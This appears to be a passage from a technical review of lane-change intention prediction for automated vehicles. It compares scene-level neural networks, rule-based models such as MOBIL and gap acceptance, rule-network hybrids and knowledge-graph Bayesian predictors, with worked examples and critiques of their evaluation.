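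The starting model was weak, though, with an F1 of 58% for left changes on Interstate 80, compared with 71% for a support vector machine on the same test scenes. Adding data on neighbouring vehicles might improve a better trajectory-only model less.

Road layout also matters. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* removes one group of inputs at a time from a model with a 3 s horizon, on highD and exiD. The full model has a macro F1 of 85.3% on exiD, with 79.2% for left changes and 81.5% for right changes. Every removal lowered the scores, modestly on highD and more on exiD, where entries and exits force many drivers to change lanes.

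Three groups mattered most on exiD: whether the adjacent lane has room, whether a gap there stays open throughout the observation window, and whether the driver would be better off in that lane. The first two describe opportunity, and the third describes motive. A gap that opens only briefly is poor evidence of a coming lane change, so a model that receives only a snapshot of the neighbouring vehicles misses useful information.

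The form in which a model receives the scene also affects its performance. *Dual-View Interaction-Aware Lane Change Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates measures of risk from the vehicles' positions and speeds. These include time to collision (TTC), how long it has been below 2.5 s, and how unevenly the risk is spread around the vehicle. Removing the part of the network that handles these measures lowered performance by about 10.5% on both NGSIM and highD. Recall for left changes on highD, for example, fell from 97.0% to 87.4%. The reduced model still had the neighbours' positions and speeds, which are enough to calculate the same measures. The drop therefore reflects the form of the data and the smaller network, and doesn't show how the model would perform without data on the neighbours.

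Lu and colleagues also hand-picked 100 safety-critical lane changes from each dataset. Their full model correctly predicted 78% of these on NGSIM and 74% on highD, compared with 24% and 19% without the risk measures. Two earlier models scored between 10% and 17%. Random guessing among three classes would score about 33%, so the hand-picked cases probably over-represent ones that ordinary models get wrong. The full model's advantage should be much smaller in everyday traffic.

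### Predicting several vehicles together

The models described so far predict one target at a time and use its neighbours only as context, so their predictions for different cars can conflict. For example, if the cars on either side of a gap in the middle lane each have a 30% chance of moving into it, and the two decisions are treated as independent, both cars would move in 9% of the time. In reality, one driver would nearly always see the other and wait.

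Scene-level prediction estimates the manoeuvres of several interacting vehicles at once. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* presents a neural network of this kind, called DSiGAT, which handles up to six vehicles. It works on three seconds of driving at ten frames a second:

1. In each frame, the network treats every vehicle as a point in a graph. It links two vehicles if they are within 100 m of each other and in the same lane or adjacent lanes. Each link has its own data, including the gap, the relative speed and the TTC.
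2. Each vehicle's description is then updated with information from the vehicles linked to it, in three rounds. After two rounds, a braking truck can affect the prediction for a car two links away.
3. The network combines the 30 frames, giving more weight to the informative ones, and calculates three manoeuvre probabilities for each vehicle.
4. It also predicts a path for each vehicle over the next four seconds.

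In the second step, the network calculates a score s for each link and turns the scores into weights. The weight of neighbour j in the update for vehicle i is

α(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) ÷ Σ exp(s(i, k))

where the sum runs over all vehicles k linked to i. The weights add up to 1, so more weight for one neighbour means less for the others.

The predicted path is an average of three paths, one for each manoeuvre, weighted by the manoeuvre probabilities. This works well when one manoeuvre is nearly certain, but if keeping the lane and moving left are equally likely, the predicted path ends with the car straddling the line between the two lanes.

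Training penalizes the network whenever two predicted paths bring vehicles within 2 m of each other. The table shows how average F1 on NGSIM rose as the components were added, starting from the model with surrounding vehicles but no graph.

| Model | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Target's motion and surrounding vehicles | 67.7 |
| + graph | 74.6 |
| + data on the links | 80.2 |
| + weighting of neighbours and frames | 85.7 |
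| + paths for each manoeuvre | 88.6 |
| + penalty for clashing paths | 90.5 |

Most of these steps change the network's design or training, so the rise from 61.8% to 90.5% doesn't measure the value of context. Adding data to the links is an exception. In the finished network, each vehicle's own inputs include its speed, lane and movement since the start of the window, but its distance from other vehicles appears only on the links. The 5.5-point gain from adding the link data therefore also comes largely from context.

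DSiGAT was 90.1% accurate on Interstate 80 and 91.0% on Highway 101, about three points ahead of the best competing model at each site. On highD, its F1 for left changes was 91.2% three seconds before time zero and 97.9% just before it. The paper calls time zero the onset of the manoeuvre, but it is the first frame with a new lane number, when the car crosses into the new lane. Many of these cars would therefore already have been drifting towards that lane when the model made its predictions.

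Vehicles also clashed in a smaller share of DSiGAT's predicted scenes. On Interstate 80, at least two vehicles came within 2 m of each other in 8.7% of its scenes, compared with 10.9% for the best competitor. Almost one scene in eleven is still physically implausible. The 2 m test is also lenient because it treats each vehicle as a single point, so two cars in the same lane could overlap by more than a metre without counting as a clash.

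DSiGAT does not completely solve the shared-gap problem either. It calculates probabilities for each vehicle separately, and the penalty applies only to the paths. An ego vehicle would still need another way to estimate the chance that both cars move into the gap.

### The price of a wider view

A simple model can process context quickly. The boosted trees with 16 inputs took about 0.02 ms per frame on a laptop, including the filter that smooths their output. DSiGAT took 168 ms per scene on a data-centre graphics processor, not counting the time needed to build the scene. A car at 33 m/s travels 5.5 m in 168 ms.

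Getting data on the surrounding vehicles is harder. The test car of Patel and colleagues used laser sensors on all sides and detected vehicles up to about 120 m away. If the target is 80 m ahead and closing on a truck 60 m further on, the truck is out of range, and it may well be hidden behind the target anyway. A model that fills in the truck's position with the default value then assumes the road ahead of the target is open, and its input no longer includes the driver's reason for changing lanes. Other methods can treat the truck's position as unknown instead.

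Tracking errors affect the measurements of every vehicle in the scene, and they grow when the model combines those measurements. With a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s, the time to collision (TTC) is 15 s. An error of up to 0.5 m/s in the closing speed can put the TTC anywhere from 12 to 20 s.

*A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* tests the effect of such errors by adding random noise to the measurements of motion and distance. Accuracy on Interstate 80 fell from 90.1% to 86.5% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 (in metres, metres per second or metres per second squared, depending on the input), and to 68.0% when the standard deviation was 0.5. The noise also affected measurements of the target's own motion, so errors in the neighbours' measurements account for only part of the loss. Lane numbers stayed correct in the test. Errors on the road could be worse,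 because assigning a vehicle to the wrong lane can make a blocked lane appear free.

More inputs also give a model more chances to learn patterns that hold only where its training data was collected. Westny and colleagues trained a model on one NGSIM site and tested it on the other, with and without inputs for vehicle type and for whether a lane exists on each side. Adding these inputs raised accuracy from 70.8% to 75.6% when the model was trained on Highway 101 and tested on Interstate 80, but lowered it from 74.4% to 72.5% when the sites were swapped.

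The likely reason is that the two roads differ. Highway 101 has an extra lane for entering and leaving the highway, where many lane changes happen. On Interstate 80, a missing lane on one side is a good sign that a driver will stay in the current lane. The model trained there apparently learned this pattern and applied it to Highway 101, where it is less reliable. Its recall for lane keeping rose from 79% to 88%, while its recall for left changes fell from 79% to 68%. Testing on the Interstate 80 data alone would not have revealed the problem.

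Even a complete and accurate view of the scene doesn't show the driver's route or mood. Two drivers can be in the same position behind a truck, and one overtakes while the other stays behind because they are in no hurry or are leaving at the next exit. A context-aware model has to give both the same probability of changing lanes. If 40% of such drivers change lanes within the prediction horizon, even the best model predicts "keep" for all of them and is wrong about that 40%.

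Patel and colleagues describe earlier systems that track the driver's face, but they use a camera inside that driver's own car, so they can't help predict another driver's lane changes. Indicator lights are visible from outside, but highD does not record them, and many drivers don't use them. Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 5,608 cut-ins in Shanghai in which nearly half of the drivers did not signal.

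## Driving rules, alone and inside neural networks

Traffic engineers wrote rules for lane changes long before anyone trained a neural network to predict them. They needed the rules for traffic simulators, where thousands of simulated drivers must decide when to change lanes. The rules use much the same scene data as the models above, but a person chose every step of the calculation, so another person can check it. Researchers have since built such rules, or quantities taken from them, into neural networks, hoping to make models that are accurate and that people can still follow.

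### Gap acceptance and Gipps

In a gap-acceptance rule, a driver changes lanes only if the gaps ahead and behind in the next lane both exceed a critical value. In the truck example, the left lane is clear ahead of the car, and the ego vehicle is 40 m behind the car. A driver with a critical gap of 30 m would pull out, and one with a critical gap of 50 m would wait.

This covers the opportunity to change lanes but not the motive. Gipps combined the two in 1986, in one of the first lane-changing models for traffic simulation. According to Khelfa and colleagues, the model accounts for safe gaps, speed, the driver's intended steering, fixed obstacles, and the presence of heavy vehicles or transit lanes. In models of this type, gaps matter only if there is a reason to change lanes.

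Jin, Knoop and colleagues (2018), in *Discretionary lane-changing behavior*, checked some simple rules from 1990s simulators against 373 real lane changes on Highway 101, filmed away from the ramps. The rules require three conditions at once:

- The driver would cover the gap to the leader within one second. This was true in about 45% of the lane changes.
- The gap ahead is larger in the next lane (38%).
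- The gap to the new follower is longer than the distance that vehicle covers in one second (60%).

Many drivers moved into a smaller gap because the vehicle ahead in that lane was faster. Jin and colleagues therefore propose comparing where the leaders in the two lanes will be in nine seconds. For example, a driver may be 20 m behind a leader moving at 10 m/s, while the leader in the next lane is only 11 m ahead but moving at 12 m/s. After nine seconds, the first leader will be 110 m from the driver's present position and the second 119 m, so the rule favours the change.

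The rule was met in 76% of the lane changes, but also by 19% of the vehicles that stayed in their lane. That is a good fit for such a simple rule, though Jin and colleagues chose the nine seconds using the same data. It would still be a poor predictor. In a sample of 900 lane-keeping moments and 100 that precede a lane change, it would correctly flag 76 changes and raise 171 false alarms, a precision of 31%.

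### MOBIL

Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published the best-known lane-changing rule in 2007. They called it MOBIL, for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". It converts the scene into accelerations and compares how hard each affected driver would accelerate or brake with and without the lane change. The incentive rule is

(a_c′ − a_c) + p[(a_n′ − a_n) + (a_o′ − a_o)] > Δa_th

where:

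- c is the vehicle that may change lanes, n is its new follower in the next lane, and o is its old follower in the present lane.
- a is a vehicle's acceleration in m/s² if c stays, and a′ is its acceleration if c changes lanes. Braking counts as negative.
- p is the politeness factor, the weight that the driver of c gives to the followers' gains and losses. At 0 the driver ignores them, and at 1 they count as much as the driver's own.
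- Δa_th is the threshold, the smallest advantage for which the driver will change lanes.

The safety rule is

a_n′ ≥ −b_safe

where b_safe is the hardest braking that the lane change may force on the new follower. A common value is 4 m/s².

Suppose the car behind the truck would have to brake at 0.5 m/s² if it stayed, but could accelerate at 0.4 m/s² in the left lane. Its own gain is 0.9 m/s². The new follower, now at a steady speed, would lose 0.6 m/s², and the old follower would gain 0.1 m/s². With p = 0.3, the left side of the incentive rule is

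0.9 + 0.3 × (−0.6 + 0.1) = 0.75 m/s²

The incentive easily exceeds the threshold of 0.1 m/s², and the new follower's braking is well within the limit, so the model predicts a lane change.

If the new follower were closer and had to brake at 5 m/s², the safety rule would forbid the change, however much the car would gain. At p = 0.3 the incentive would be negative anyway (−0.57). But a driver with p = 0 ignores the follower's loss, so only the safety rule would prevent the change.

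Politeness can also favour a lane change. If a fast vehicle close behind would gain 2 m/s² from a clear lane, that adds 0.6 m/s² to the incentive to change lanes at p = 0.3, enough to make a driver with nothing to gain change lanes. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* describes this as a "pushy" driver getting a slower one to move over.

The accelerations come from a separate car-following model, usually the Intelligent Driver Model:

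a = α[1 − (v ÷ v₀)⁴ − (s* ÷ s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + v(v − v_l) ÷ 2√(αβ)

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v_l its leader's speed and s the gap between them. The driver's preferences are the desired speed v₀, the desired time headway T, the gap at standstill s₀, the maximum acceleration α and the comfortable braking β. Together they give s*, the driver's desired gap. If the real gap is much shorter, the last term in the first equation dominates and the vehicle brakes.

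On European motorways, drivers overtake on the left and then return to the right. A version of MOBIL for these roads has a higher threshold for moving left and a lower one for moving right, and the only follower it accounts for is the one in the left lane.

### From a simulated driver to a real one

To use MOBIL as a predictor, the ego vehicle treats the target as c, fills in the measured gaps and speeds, and applies both rules to each adjacent lane. If a change to the left satisfies both rules, the ego vehicle predicts "left".

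*Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022) builds on MOBIL to choose lanes for connected automated vehicles. Here, as in a simulator, the rule chooses the vehicle's lane instead of predicting a driver's choice, so it can't make a wrong prediction. Simulator tests also don't necessarily show whether the rule matches individual people. Hofinger and Fellendorf (2023), in *Lane change behavior on motorways based on naturalistic trajectory data*, note that researchers often validate lane-change models only on totals, such as the number of lane changes. A simulator can get that number right even if the wrong cars change lanes.

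Khelfa and colleagues tested MOBIL on individual cars on two-lane carriageways in highD, two seconds before the crossing. They fitted its parameters separately for each lane. For comparison, they trained several other models on the gaps and speed differences between each car and four surrounding vehicles, leaving out lateral motion. These included a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and converts the sum into a probability, and a neural network with only two hidden units.

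| Model | Left changes missed | False alarms in right lane | Right changes missed | False alarms in left lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBIL | 54.5% | 2.7% | 54.9% | 2.2% |
| Logistic regression | 31.0% | 2.1% | 46.2% | 1.5% |
| Small neural network | 22.8% | 2.2% | 33.3% | 1.9% |

MOBIL missed more than half of the lane changes. The gaps and speeds contain useful information that its formula doesn't extract. MOBIL's simplicity isn't the main reason for the misses, because a logistic regression is at least as easy to check and did better on every measure.

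The fitted parameters are part of the problem. Khelfa and colleagues estimated the politeness parameter p at 0.53 for left changes, with a standard deviation of 0.27. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the data barely constrain the estimate of how polite these drivers were. The fitted desired headway was 1.0 s in the right lane and 4.0 s in the left. Drivers are unlikely to want four times the headway after moving over one lane, so this parameter was probably compensating for errors elsewhere in the model.

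*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) uses standard parameter values from the literature instead of fitting them, because lane changes in highD are too rare for reliable estimates. Both approaches use the same values for every driver. In the worked case, if the own gain were 0.2 m/s² instead of 0.9, a driver with p = 0.3 would stay in the lane but one with p = 0 would change lanes, and the ego vehicle can't tell which kind of driver is ahead of it.

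MOBIL also anticipates poorly. Hofbaur, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of two rule-based lane change models utilising naturalistic vehicle trajectory data*, found that it treats close but faster vehicles in the next lane as obstacles, while real drivers often don't. This can happen because the car-following formula can give braking even when the gap is growing. For a car at 30 m/s whose new leader would be 15 m ahead at 31 m/s, with T = 1 s, s₀ = 2 m, v₀ = 40 m/s, α = 1.5 m/s² and β = 2 m/s², the desired gap is about 23 m, and the formula gives braking of 2.6 m/s². Many drivers would move in behind that leader anyway. In Jin and colleagues' data, 161 of the 373 drivers moved behind a faster leader even though the gap was no larger than the one they left.

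Some lane changes have nothing to do with acceleration. Erdmann's description of a lane-changing model for traffic simulation lists strategic, cooperative, tactical and regulatory motives. A driver heading for an exit has a strategic motive and may well give up speed to reach it. A simulator has each vehicle's route and can add a large bonus for the exit lane, but the ego vehicle has no access to the target's route.

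Finally, MOBIL ignores sideways movement, so it can predict "keep" for a car that is already halfway across the line. This is most likely in a dangerous cut-in, where the safety rule forbids the change because the new follower has to brake hard. If the ego vehicle is that follower, the rule fails when a warning is most important. Khelfa and colleagues' combined machine-learning models made almost no errors at two seconds when given all 24 measurements, including lateral speed and acceleration.

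### Where a rule can enter a network

A neural network can make up for many of these gaps by learning from examples. Whether the rule still counts for anything depends on where it enters the network. Take the rule that a vehicle can't move left if there is no lane on its left:

| Place of the rule | Effect when there is no left lane |
|---|---|
| Output | "Left" gets a probability of zero, whatever the network has calculated |
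| Training | The network was penalized for predicting "left" in such cases and usually avoids it |
| Input | The network receives the fact that there is no left lane and may or may not use it |

An assessor can rely on the rule only if it constrains the output. A penalty in training makes violations less common but doesn't rule them out. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*, for example, penalizes clashing paths in training, which makes clashes rarer, but the trained network still predicts some.

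### Rules as inputs

Most hybrids use their rules to calculate inputs for a neural network. Han, Jing and Özgüner (2019), in *Driving Intention Recognition and Lane Change Prediction on the Highway*, kept MOBIL's incentive formula but dropped its threshold. Every tenth of a second, they calculated the incentives for a left and a right change, with p set to 0.35. A recurrent network received both numbers, two fitted car-following parameters, and the positions, speeds and lanes of seven vehicles.

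On Interstate 80 data, these four extra inputs raised precision for left changes from 46% to 79% and recall for right changes from 30% to 70%. The recall figure is rough because the whole dataset had only 80 right changes. The extra inputs were calculated from vehicle movements that the network already received, so the gain suggests that it had too few examples to learn the calculation itself. The formula only supplied features, so the network could still learn to predict a change when the incentive was negative.

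*Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* uses a much larger set of hand-made features that describe how the scene changes over the observation window. Some resemble MOBIL's comparison between staying and moving. For each lane, the model adds up the risks from the vehicle ahead, the vehicle behind, the size and stability of the gap, and the general pressure of traffic. It then calculates the benefit of moving left as the risk in the present lane minus the risk in the left lane.

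Another feature, the feasibility margin, shows whether a gap will last long enough:

feasibility margin = expected lifetime of the gap − time needed to complete the lane change

If the smallest usable gap is 20 m, a 40 m gap closing at 4 m/s has an expected lifetime of 5 s. A driver who needs 4 s has a margin of 1 s. If the gap is closing at 8 m/s, its expected lifetime is 2.5 s and the margin is −1.5 s.

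A recurrent network separately turns the raw trajectory into a list of learned numbers. The model joins this list to the hand-made features and passes everything to boosted trees, which calculate the three probabilities. The macro F1 scores, in per cent, show what each part contributes:

| Data and horizon | Trees, ordinary features | Trees, features of change over time | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
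| highD, 1 s | 93.6 | 94.3 | 95.1 |
| highD, 3 s | 87.6 | 88.3 | 88.7 |
| exiD, 1 s | 90.0 | 92.0 | 93.9 |
| exiD, 3 s | 78.2 | 82.1 | 85.3 |

The test recordings came from sites that were not in the training data, which makes these scores more convincing than most. The hand-made features help much more near ramps than on straight roads.

However, no traffic rule limits the result, so the trees can predict "left" even when the feasibility margin is negative. The only rule at the output penalizes a missed lane change more than a false alarm, so the model can predict a change even when "keep" is more probable. If the penalty for a miss is five times that for a false alarm and only "left" and "keep" are possible, the model predicts "left" when the probability of "left" exceeds one in six.

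*Knowledge-Driven Lane Change Prediction for Secure and Reliable Internet of Vehicles* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes KLEP, a network that uses fewer inputs, namely the target's speed and acceleration and its TTC with surrounding vehicles in five positions. The "knowledge" is mostly in how the network arranges these inputs in a graph. Each input is linked to one of two groups, the vehicle's own state or its safety, and both groups are linked to a vehicle node. Unlike the knowledge graphs in the next section, this graph contains no statements about driving. A small filter condenses five seconds of each input, and a graph transformer passes the results along the links to the vehicle node, where the network calculates the three probabilities.

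Lu and colleagues report average improvements of 6.2% on NGSIM and 7.1% on highD over the best competing model, an ordinary transformer. On a measure of early warning, the improvements were 53.0% and 67.2%. For this measure, they assume that drivers prepare for two seconds before starting a lane change, and they count the share of changes for which the first correct prediction comes within the first 0.4 s of that period. A model can score well even if its prediction later flips back to "keep", and false alarms don't lower the score. The large improvements are therefore weak evidence of how useful the warnings would be on the road.

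KLEP's training rewards correct labels and contains no penalty for breaking a driving rule. The knowledge supplies features and shapes the network's structure, but nothing restricts the network's output.

The language of constraints is stronger in Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowLCP*, a network from some of the same researchers. It has one transformer for the manoeuvre and another for the path, and both receive three seconds of positions, speeds and accelerations for the target and its neighbours. Three kinds of knowledge go into them:

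- Measures of collision risk, based on TTC, help predict the manoeuvre.
- A path from a simple physical model of a car helps predict the real path.
- A signal from the first transformer, meant to show how strong the driver's intention is, also helps predict the path.

The network encodes each kind of knowledge and adds it to every attention layer, which divides its weight between that knowledge and the recorded movements. The vehicle and its six neighbours, recorded over 30 time steps, give 210 items of movement. If all items scored equally, one added item of knowledge would get 1/211 of the weight, less than half a per cent. Training can raise that share or reduce it to almost nothing.

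The "kinematic constraints" are therefore inputs too. The training penalizes wrong manoeuvres and distance from the true path, but it has no separate penalty for physically impossible paths, and no later step removes them. Lu and colleagues found that this knowledge makes the predicted paths more accurate. Without it, the typical error on NGSIM lane changes rose from 3.87 m to 4.14 m. This result doesn't show that a car could follow every predicted path.

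KnowLCP's precision and recall for lane changes are between 97% and 98% on both datasets, compared with between 88% and 91% for the best earlier model. Removing the risk measures lowered recall for left changes on highD from 97.6% to 91.8%. Feeding the knowledge in alongside the ordinary inputs, instead of into each layer, lowered the same recall to 93.9%.

These scores are weaker evidence of anticipation than they appear. Each lane-change example runs from two seconds before the lane change starts to four seconds after. If the first three seconds are the input and the last three are the path to be predicted, the network makes its prediction one second after the lane change has started.

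### Rules at the output

An older and simpler hybrid comes closest to a real constraint. Wang, Hou and Zeng (2022), in *Lane-Change Intention Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles Using BiLSTM-CRF Models with Rule Embedding*, place a conditional random field on top of a recurrent network. This extra layer chooses a whole sequence of labels at once. It gives each possible sequence the score

Σ [network's score for label y_t at time t + transition score from y_(t−1) to y_t]

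and picks the sequence with the highest total. With three manoeuvres, the transition scores form a table of nine numbers that anyone can read. If an engineer sets the score for jumping straight from "left" to "right" to minus infinity, no sequence with that jump can win. A large negative number would only make the jump unlikely.

Wang and colleagues use the transitions to build in traffic rules and the experience of skilled drivers. Their model reached an accuracy of 97.22%, higher than that of the recurrent network alone. But accuracy is a poor measure of performance on rare lane changes, and it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the rules and how much from the extra layer. A transition table can also forbid one label from following another, but a rule about gaps would need transition scores that depend on the scene.

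A hard constraint on a prediction is dangerous because the other driver doesn't have to obey it. If a rule sets the probability of "left" to zero beside a solid line, the ego vehicle gets no warning of a driver who crosses that line. About 40% of the real lane changes in Jin and colleagues' sample left the new follower less than one second of travel behind the target, so a predictor that ruled out such changes would have missed them. The same kind of rule makes more sense as a limit on the ego vehicle's own behaviour, because the ego vehicle can be made to follow it. For other vehicles, the safest constraints exclude only what is physically impossible, and even a rule that excludes "left" when there is no lane on the left fails if a driver swerves onto the hard shoulder.

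### How much of a hybrid a person can follow

All four main hybrids are claimed to be interpretable, but the evidence is thin. Lu and colleagues base their claim for KLEP on its attention weights, which show how much of each input the network mixes into its result. For left changes, the TTC to the vehicle behind on the left had the most weight of any safety input, and that weight fell as the TTC rose. They take this as proof of "strong interpretability" because it matches what one would expect on the road.

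The pattern is plausible, but a high weight doesn't show whether an input makes a lane change more or less likely. A fast vehicle approaching from behind on the left should make a left change less likely, but the weight would be just as high if the network had wrongly learned the opposite. A better test would change the TTC and check which way the prediction moves.

The evidence for KnowLCP has the same weakness. With the added knowledge, the manoeuvre transformer gave more weight to surrounding vehicles, and the path transformer gave more to the target itself. Lu and colleagues conclude that the knowledge matches human driving and makes lane changes more interpretable. But these weights are averages, and they don't explain why the network predicted a left change for a particular car. Wang and colleagues say their method can find the inputs that contribute most to a prediction. That is useful,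 but an opaque network still produces the scores that enter their readable transition table.

The physics-informed model has the best starting point for explanation because its hand-made features have names and formulas, although its trees also use the recurrent network's learned numbers, which have no names. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* suggests that a system could explain a prediction by pointing to rising risk, a lasting gap and a feasible manoeuvre. But it doesn't explain any real prediction this way or test whether such an explanation would reflect what the trees did.

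Even a named feature can mislead. The model's measure of traffic pressure uses the size of the speed difference but ignores its sign, so a vehicle 20 m behind that is dropping back at 5 m/s adds as much pressure as one catching up at 5 m/s. An engineer can find this problem by reading the formula, which isn't possible with a learned feature.

Without the recurrent network, every input to the model would be a named quantity. Removing it lowers macro F1 at a 3 s horizon by about half a point on highD and 3.3 points on exiD, so this opaque half of the model adds very little on straight motorways. The remaining trees are too numerous to follow all at once, but an engineer could trace any single prediction back to quantities such as the feasibility margin and check each one against the recorded traffic.

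## Knowledge graphs with Bayesian inference

A research group at the University of Alcalá in Spain built a predictor that describes each moment in phrases such as "high risk ahead" instead of measurements. It stores these phrases in a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that each link two things by a named relation, and uses Bayes' rule to find the manoeuvre that fits them best. Manzour and colleagues published the first version in 2023. In *Explainable Lane Change Prediction for Near-Crash Scenarios Using Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2025), Manzour, Ballardini and colleagues added more inputs and trained the predictor on dangerous lane changes as well as ordinary ones.

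### From measurements to words

The first version has seven inputs:

- the target's lateral speed
- its lateral acceleration
- five TTC values, for the vehicle ahead in its own lane and the vehicles ahead and behind in each adjacent lane

Each input has three categories. Lateral speed and acceleration are classed as "left", "straight" (or "zero") or "right", with limits two standard deviations from the mean. A TTC of 0 to 4 s is "high risk", 4 to 10 s is "medium risk", and a longer or negative TTC is "low risk".

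The TTC limits come from earlier research on drivers following another car. One of those studies found a strong link between TTC and braking only when TTC was below 4 s. Manzour and colleagues use the same limits for vehicles in the adjacent lanes, although a driver may judge a car approaching from behind differently from one straight ahead.

Suppose the target vehicle is driving straight along the middle lane at 30 m/s, with these vehicles around it:

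| Surrounding vehicle | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | TTC (s) | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, own lane | 24 | 22 | 3 | High risk |
| Behind, right lane | 14 | 34 | 3.5 | High risk |
| Behind, left lane | 60 | 33 | 20 | Low risk |
| Ahead, left lane | 50 | 35 | −10 | Low risk |
| Ahead, right lane | 40 | 32 | −20 | Low risk |

The first three categories match an example in the 2023 paper, but the distances and speeds are invented. Staying in the lane or moving right would be dangerous, so a left change is likely.

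An advantage of coarse categories is that a sensor error may not change them. In the earlier example, the error could put the TTC anywhere from 12 to 20 s, but the category would be "low risk" throughout. Near a limit, however, a tiny difference can change the category. If the target closed on the vehicle 24 m ahead at 6 m/s, the TTC would be 4 s and the risk high, but at 5.9 m/s the risk would be medium. Yet a TTC of half a second gets the same "high risk" label as one of 4 s.

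The handling of negative TTC values is a bigger problem. If the vehicle ahead is only 10 m away but slightly faster, the TTC is negative and the category is "low risk", even though the target is following at a headway of a third of a second. Manzour and colleagues point out that any braking by the vehicle ahead could lead to a collision, but the first version has no headway or distance input to reveal the danger. It also has no lane input, so it can't distinguish a free left lane from a missing one.

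### From words to triples

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. If the target has the number 638, its triples include:

- (vehicle, HAS_CHILD, 638)
- (638, PRECEDING_TTC_IS, highRiskPreceding)
- (638, RIGHT_FOLLOWING_TTC_IS, highRiskRightFollowing)
- (638, LEFT_FOLLOWING_TTC_IS, lowRiskLeftFollowing)
- (638, INTENTION_IS, LLC)

LLC stands for left lane change. During training, the last triple comes from the recording, which shows what the driver did next. Four more triples cover the remaining inputs, making nine for each moment.

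Each car gets a new number in every video frame, so the graph represents it as a different vehicle each time. The predictor therefore uses each frame in isolation and can't detect, for example, that a gap has been shrinking for three seconds.

The graph for the first version describes 39,304 such moments from the first 48 highD recordings. Manzour and colleagues kept the other 12 recordings for testing. The graph contains only descriptions of recorded moments, without any traffic rules or driving experience.

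Rules could be added in principle. *RAG-based Explainable Prediction of Road Users Behaviors for Automated Driving* (Manzour Hussien, Melo and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach to predict whether pedestrians would cross a road, and added rules that a separate algorithm had extracted from the data. With these rules, F1 rose from 86% to 87% on one dataset and from 81% to 84% on another. The paper did not test added rules for lane-change prediction.

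### From triples to vectors

The next step turns every item in the graph into a vector, here a list of 100 numbers. The method, TransE, treats a relation as a step from the subject to the object. Training adjusts the vectors so that, for true triples,

subject + relation ≈ object

The score of a triple is higher the shorter the distance between the two sides:

score = −‖subject + relation − object‖

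With two numbers per vector instead of 100, vehicle 638 might be at (1, 2) and the relation PRECEDING_TTC_IS might be the step (3, −1). Their sum is (4, 1). If highRiskPreceding is at (4.1, 0.9), its distance from that point is 0.14, so the triple is plausible. If lowRiskPreceding is at (2, 4), its distance is 3.6, so that triple is much less plausible.

For each true triple, the training procedure makes five false ones by replacing the subject or object with another item. It then adjusts the vectors so that true triples score better than false ones. Items that appear in similar facts end up with similar vectors.

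A new car has no vector because it was not in the training data, so the predictor can't score the triple that links the car to a left lane change. The predictor does have vectors for the words that describe the car, such as highRiskPreceding, and Bayes' rule can be used to combine them.

### From vectors to a prediction

For a manoeuvre h and evidence e, Bayes' rule is

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) ÷ P(e)

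P(h) is the prior, the probability of the manoeuvre before any evidence. P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the driver is about to carry out that manoeuvre. The predictor treats the pieces of evidence as independent and multiplies their probabilities:

P(e | h) = P(e₁ | h) × P(e₂ | h) × … × P(eₙ | h)

P(e) = P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … × P(eₙ)

Each probability comes from the score of a triple. For P(left), the triple is (vehicle, INTENTION_IS, LLC), where "vehicle" is the general item linked to every car in the graph. For P(high risk ahead | left), it is (highRiskPreceding, INTENTION_IS, LLC). The predictor repeats the calculation for each of the three manoeuvres and chooses the one with the highest result. P(e) is the same for all three, so it doesn't affect the choice.

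The table applies this to the three main pieces of evidence about vehicle 638. The priors are the shares of the three manoeuvres in the training data, and the other probabilities are invented.

| | Left | Keep | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| High risk ahead | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| High risk from right follower | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Low risk from left follower | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
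| Product | 0.00393 | 0.00098 | 0.00011 |
| Share of the total | 78% | 20% | 2% |

The last row divides each product by the sum of the three. (Dividing by P(e) as defined above would not generally make the results add up to 100%.)

Such a table makes the effect of each piece of evidence easy to read. High risk ahead is six times as probable before a left change as before lane keeping (0.30 ÷ 0.05), so it multiplies the odds of "left" against "keep" by six. High risk from the right follower multiplies these odds by only 1.2, and its main effect is to make a right change less likely.

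In their 2025 paper, Manzour and colleagues explain a left-change prediction by comparing the probability of each category under the three manoeuvres. "High risk ahead" has its highest probability under a left change, while "moving straight" does not, so they identify the risk ahead as the main reason for the prediction.

A highD scene from Manzour Hussien and colleagues shows how a change in one risk category can change the prediction. Six seconds before a left lane change, the target vehicle faced medium risk ahead and high risk from the left follower, and the model predicted "keep". Two seconds later, the risk from the left follower had dropped to low and the model predicted "left", although the target was not yet moving sideways.

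### Counting the same evidence twice

The independence assumption makes the calculation easy to follow but is clearly wrong for some inputs. A car with no lateral speed usually has no lateral acceleration either, so the second fact adds little to the first, but the predictor counts both in full.

Suppose "moving straight" has a probability of 0.95 before lane keeping and 0.4 before either kind of lane change. Adding it to the table lowers the share for a left change from 78% to 62%. Adding "zero lateral acceleration" with the same probabilities lowers that share further to 41%, and the prediction changes to "keep" at 58%. If the two facts always occurred together, adding the second should not have changed the shares.

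This kind of error tends to delay warnings, because a car normally has no lateral speed or acceleration before its driver begins to pull out. TTC values can also overlap. For example, if the target brakes, its TTC to every vehicle ahead and behind changes at once. In their causal study, Manzour and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier models ignored dependencies between the inputs, and replace the independence assumption with a learned network of causes.

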